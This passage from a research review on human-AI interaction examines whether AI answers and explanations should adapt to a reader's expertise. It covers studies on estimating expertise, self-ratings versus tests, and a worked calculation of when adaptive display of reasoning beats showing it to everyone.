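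GPT-4.1's estimates were off by 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.49 when it had only the wording. The best earlier method was off by 1.16, but this is a weak standard. About half of the 1,270 queries came from self-described novices, so labelling every query "novice" would have been off by only 0.95. GPT-4.1 also saw ten of the same student's other queries with her ratings of them, so part of its accuracy came from her own ratings. It identified novices much better than experts (scores of 0.86 and 0.43 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1), though only 45 queries came from self-described experts.

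The students rated their satisfaction with answers written for their level at an average of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. The tailored answers used the students' own ratings of their expertise, not the system's estimates. Park and colleagues later tested the estimates with 16 of the same students, who gave 3.98 to answers based on the estimates, 4.01 to answers based on their own ratings and 3.59 to answers based on neither. Asking people how much they know therefore worked about as well as analysing their typing, and it is less intrusive.

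The experiment measured whether the text suited its readers, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. The students took a quiz at the end, but they had seen both versions of every answer, so their scores can't show which version was better. The answers for experts also didn't withdraw guidance in the way Kalyuga recommends. In one chemistry example, the expert version included formal theory that the ordinary answer lacked.

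Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, instead built a system, PASSING, that asks the user a question or two about what they know and how they think about the topic, then writes an answer for their level. Cao and Huang argue that the query alone reveals too little about expertise. When they had GPT-4o guess the user's expertise from the same query five times, its guesses often differed, and with some methods it usually declined to guess. However, the queries were exam questions, not requests from real users, so declining was reasonable.

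To test PASSING with people, Cao and Huang asked ten graduate students in computer science and AI to play users at five levels of expertise. The system identified the assigned level in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the language model and the set of questions, compared with 20% for random guessing. Real users would probably be harder to classify, because the students followed a guide based on the same theory of expertise that PASSING used to classify them. The students also rated how factually accurate, comprehensible and satisfying the answers were, with a reference answer to check the facts against, but they never had to decide for themselves whether to accept an answer.

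*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, describes a similar gap. It calls expertise in the subject central to any accurate measure, but finds that studies often don't relate this expertise to their measures.

### Letting readers open the steps

A system that shows its answer and keeps the reasoning behind a button doesn't need to estimate anyone's expertise. The glossary experiments give this design some support, because knowledgeable students did better with definitions they could look up than with definitions they could hardly avoid.

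Beginners may not know when they need help, though. Kalyuga reports that giving learners control over their lessons has harmed their results more often than it has improved them, and he recommends it only for people who already know enough to choose well. But in a small pilot study on dietetics, learners scored 0.25 standard deviations higher when they picked one of several suitable tasks the program had selected than when the program made every choice.

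An experienced nurse checking an AI's answer will open the reasoning steps if the drip rate looks wrong to her, but a student who doesn't know what rate to expect can't tell which answers need checking. It would therefore make sense to leave the steps open by default and let experts close them. An expert who makes the same mistake as the AI would still have no reason to check the steps.

### How to measure expertise

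In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) learned how hard it can be to tell experts from novices. They wanted to compare how data scientists use SHAP, a tool that shows how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They recruited people online with an established test of AI literacy, and 400 of them scored high. In interviews, most of them turned out to know less than their scores suggested and to be using generative AI during the study. A self-rating questionnaire didn't help, because almost everyone rated themselves highly.

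The researchers started again, recruiting through universities, professional groups and people they trusted. They sorted applicants by test score, interviewed them about their training and work, and reassigned the few whose knowledge didn't match their scores. This left 12 experts and 11 novices, who used SHAP to explore data about passengers on the *Titanic* and then answered ten questions about a model's predictions.

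The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. This difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about seven points, so it is weak evidence of an expertise reversal. Also, nobody answered the questions without access to SHAP. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to working style, since novices studied the charts closely while experts skimmed them and relied more on their own hypotheses. The literacy test measured general knowledge of AI, not fluency in reading SHAP charts.

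The experts preferred the denser charts, which let them draw their own conclusions, and one called the simple ones "too simplistic". Experts may therefore want less explanation but more evidence, so a display that gives them only the answer could leave out the evidence they would use.

Self-ratings were more informative in Park and colleagues' experiment. Students who called themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7 out of 9 on the quiz, while self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8. The ratings may have worked better because they were about one specific topic and the students had little to gain by exaggerating, whereas Naqvi and colleagues' applicants were trying to get into a paid study.

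The most direct measure of a reader's expertise is a short test on the same kind of task. A law firm could have its staff judge a few contract clauses with known answers, without AI, and use the results to decide who sees the AI's reasoning. Morrison and colleagues sorted their birdwatchers with a similar test. Training and years of experience are still worth recording, because a large mismatch with the test score may mean that someone had help or that the test was poor.

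### How accurate the estimate must be

An adaptive display can do worse than a fixed one if it misclassifies too many readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the readers are novices who gain 6 percentage points of accuracy from seeing the reasoning, and half are experts who lose 2. Showing it to everyone raises average accuracy by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, while showing it only to novices raises the average by 3.

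If the system misjudges a share *e* of each group, it hides the reasoning from some novices, who lose their gain, and shows it to some experts, who do worse. The average gain is then 0.5 × 6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 2 × *e* = 3 − 4*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 25%.

| Share of each group misjudged | Average gain from adapting the display |
|---|---|
| 0% | +3.0 |
| 10% | +2.6 |
| 25% | +2.0, the same as showing the reasoning to everyone |
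| 40% | +1.4 |
| 50% | +1.0 |

The limit depends mostly on how much experts lose. If novices gain *g* points and experts lose *l*, adapting the display is better only when *e* is below *l* / (*g* + *l*). If experts lose half a point instead of 2, the limit falls from 25% to about 8%. If the benefit fades for experts but they lose nothing, adapting never improves accuracy.

Hiding the reasoning from a novice is also a worse mistake than showing it to an expert, because it loses 6 points rather than 2. The system should therefore hide the reasoning only when it is more than 75% sure that the reader is an expert.

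PASSING misjudged 23% to 44% of its role-players, but we can't compare these figures directly with the 25% limit because PASSING chose among five levels. Mistaking a novice for an advanced beginner would make no difference to a system that only decides whether to show the reasoning.

### If novices gain only by deferring

The calculation uses a fixed gain of 6 points for novices, but if they gain only by deferring to the AI, the benefit shrinks as the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose the reasoning raises novices' accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, as before. At 60% they gain 2, and at 50% they gain nothing. If experts still lose 2 points when the AI is right 50% of the time, the best policy is to show nobody the reasoning, however well the system can recognise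 novices.

Two recent experiments suggest this is a realistic concern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the improvement doesn't show that people got better at telling the two apart.

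Even when the AI is right 80% of the time, the net gain of 6 points comes from eight extra right answers and two extra errors in every 100 decisions, and the errors may matter more, as missed melanomas would. An adaptive system would still show the reasoning to novices, the readers least able to notice the AI's mistakes.
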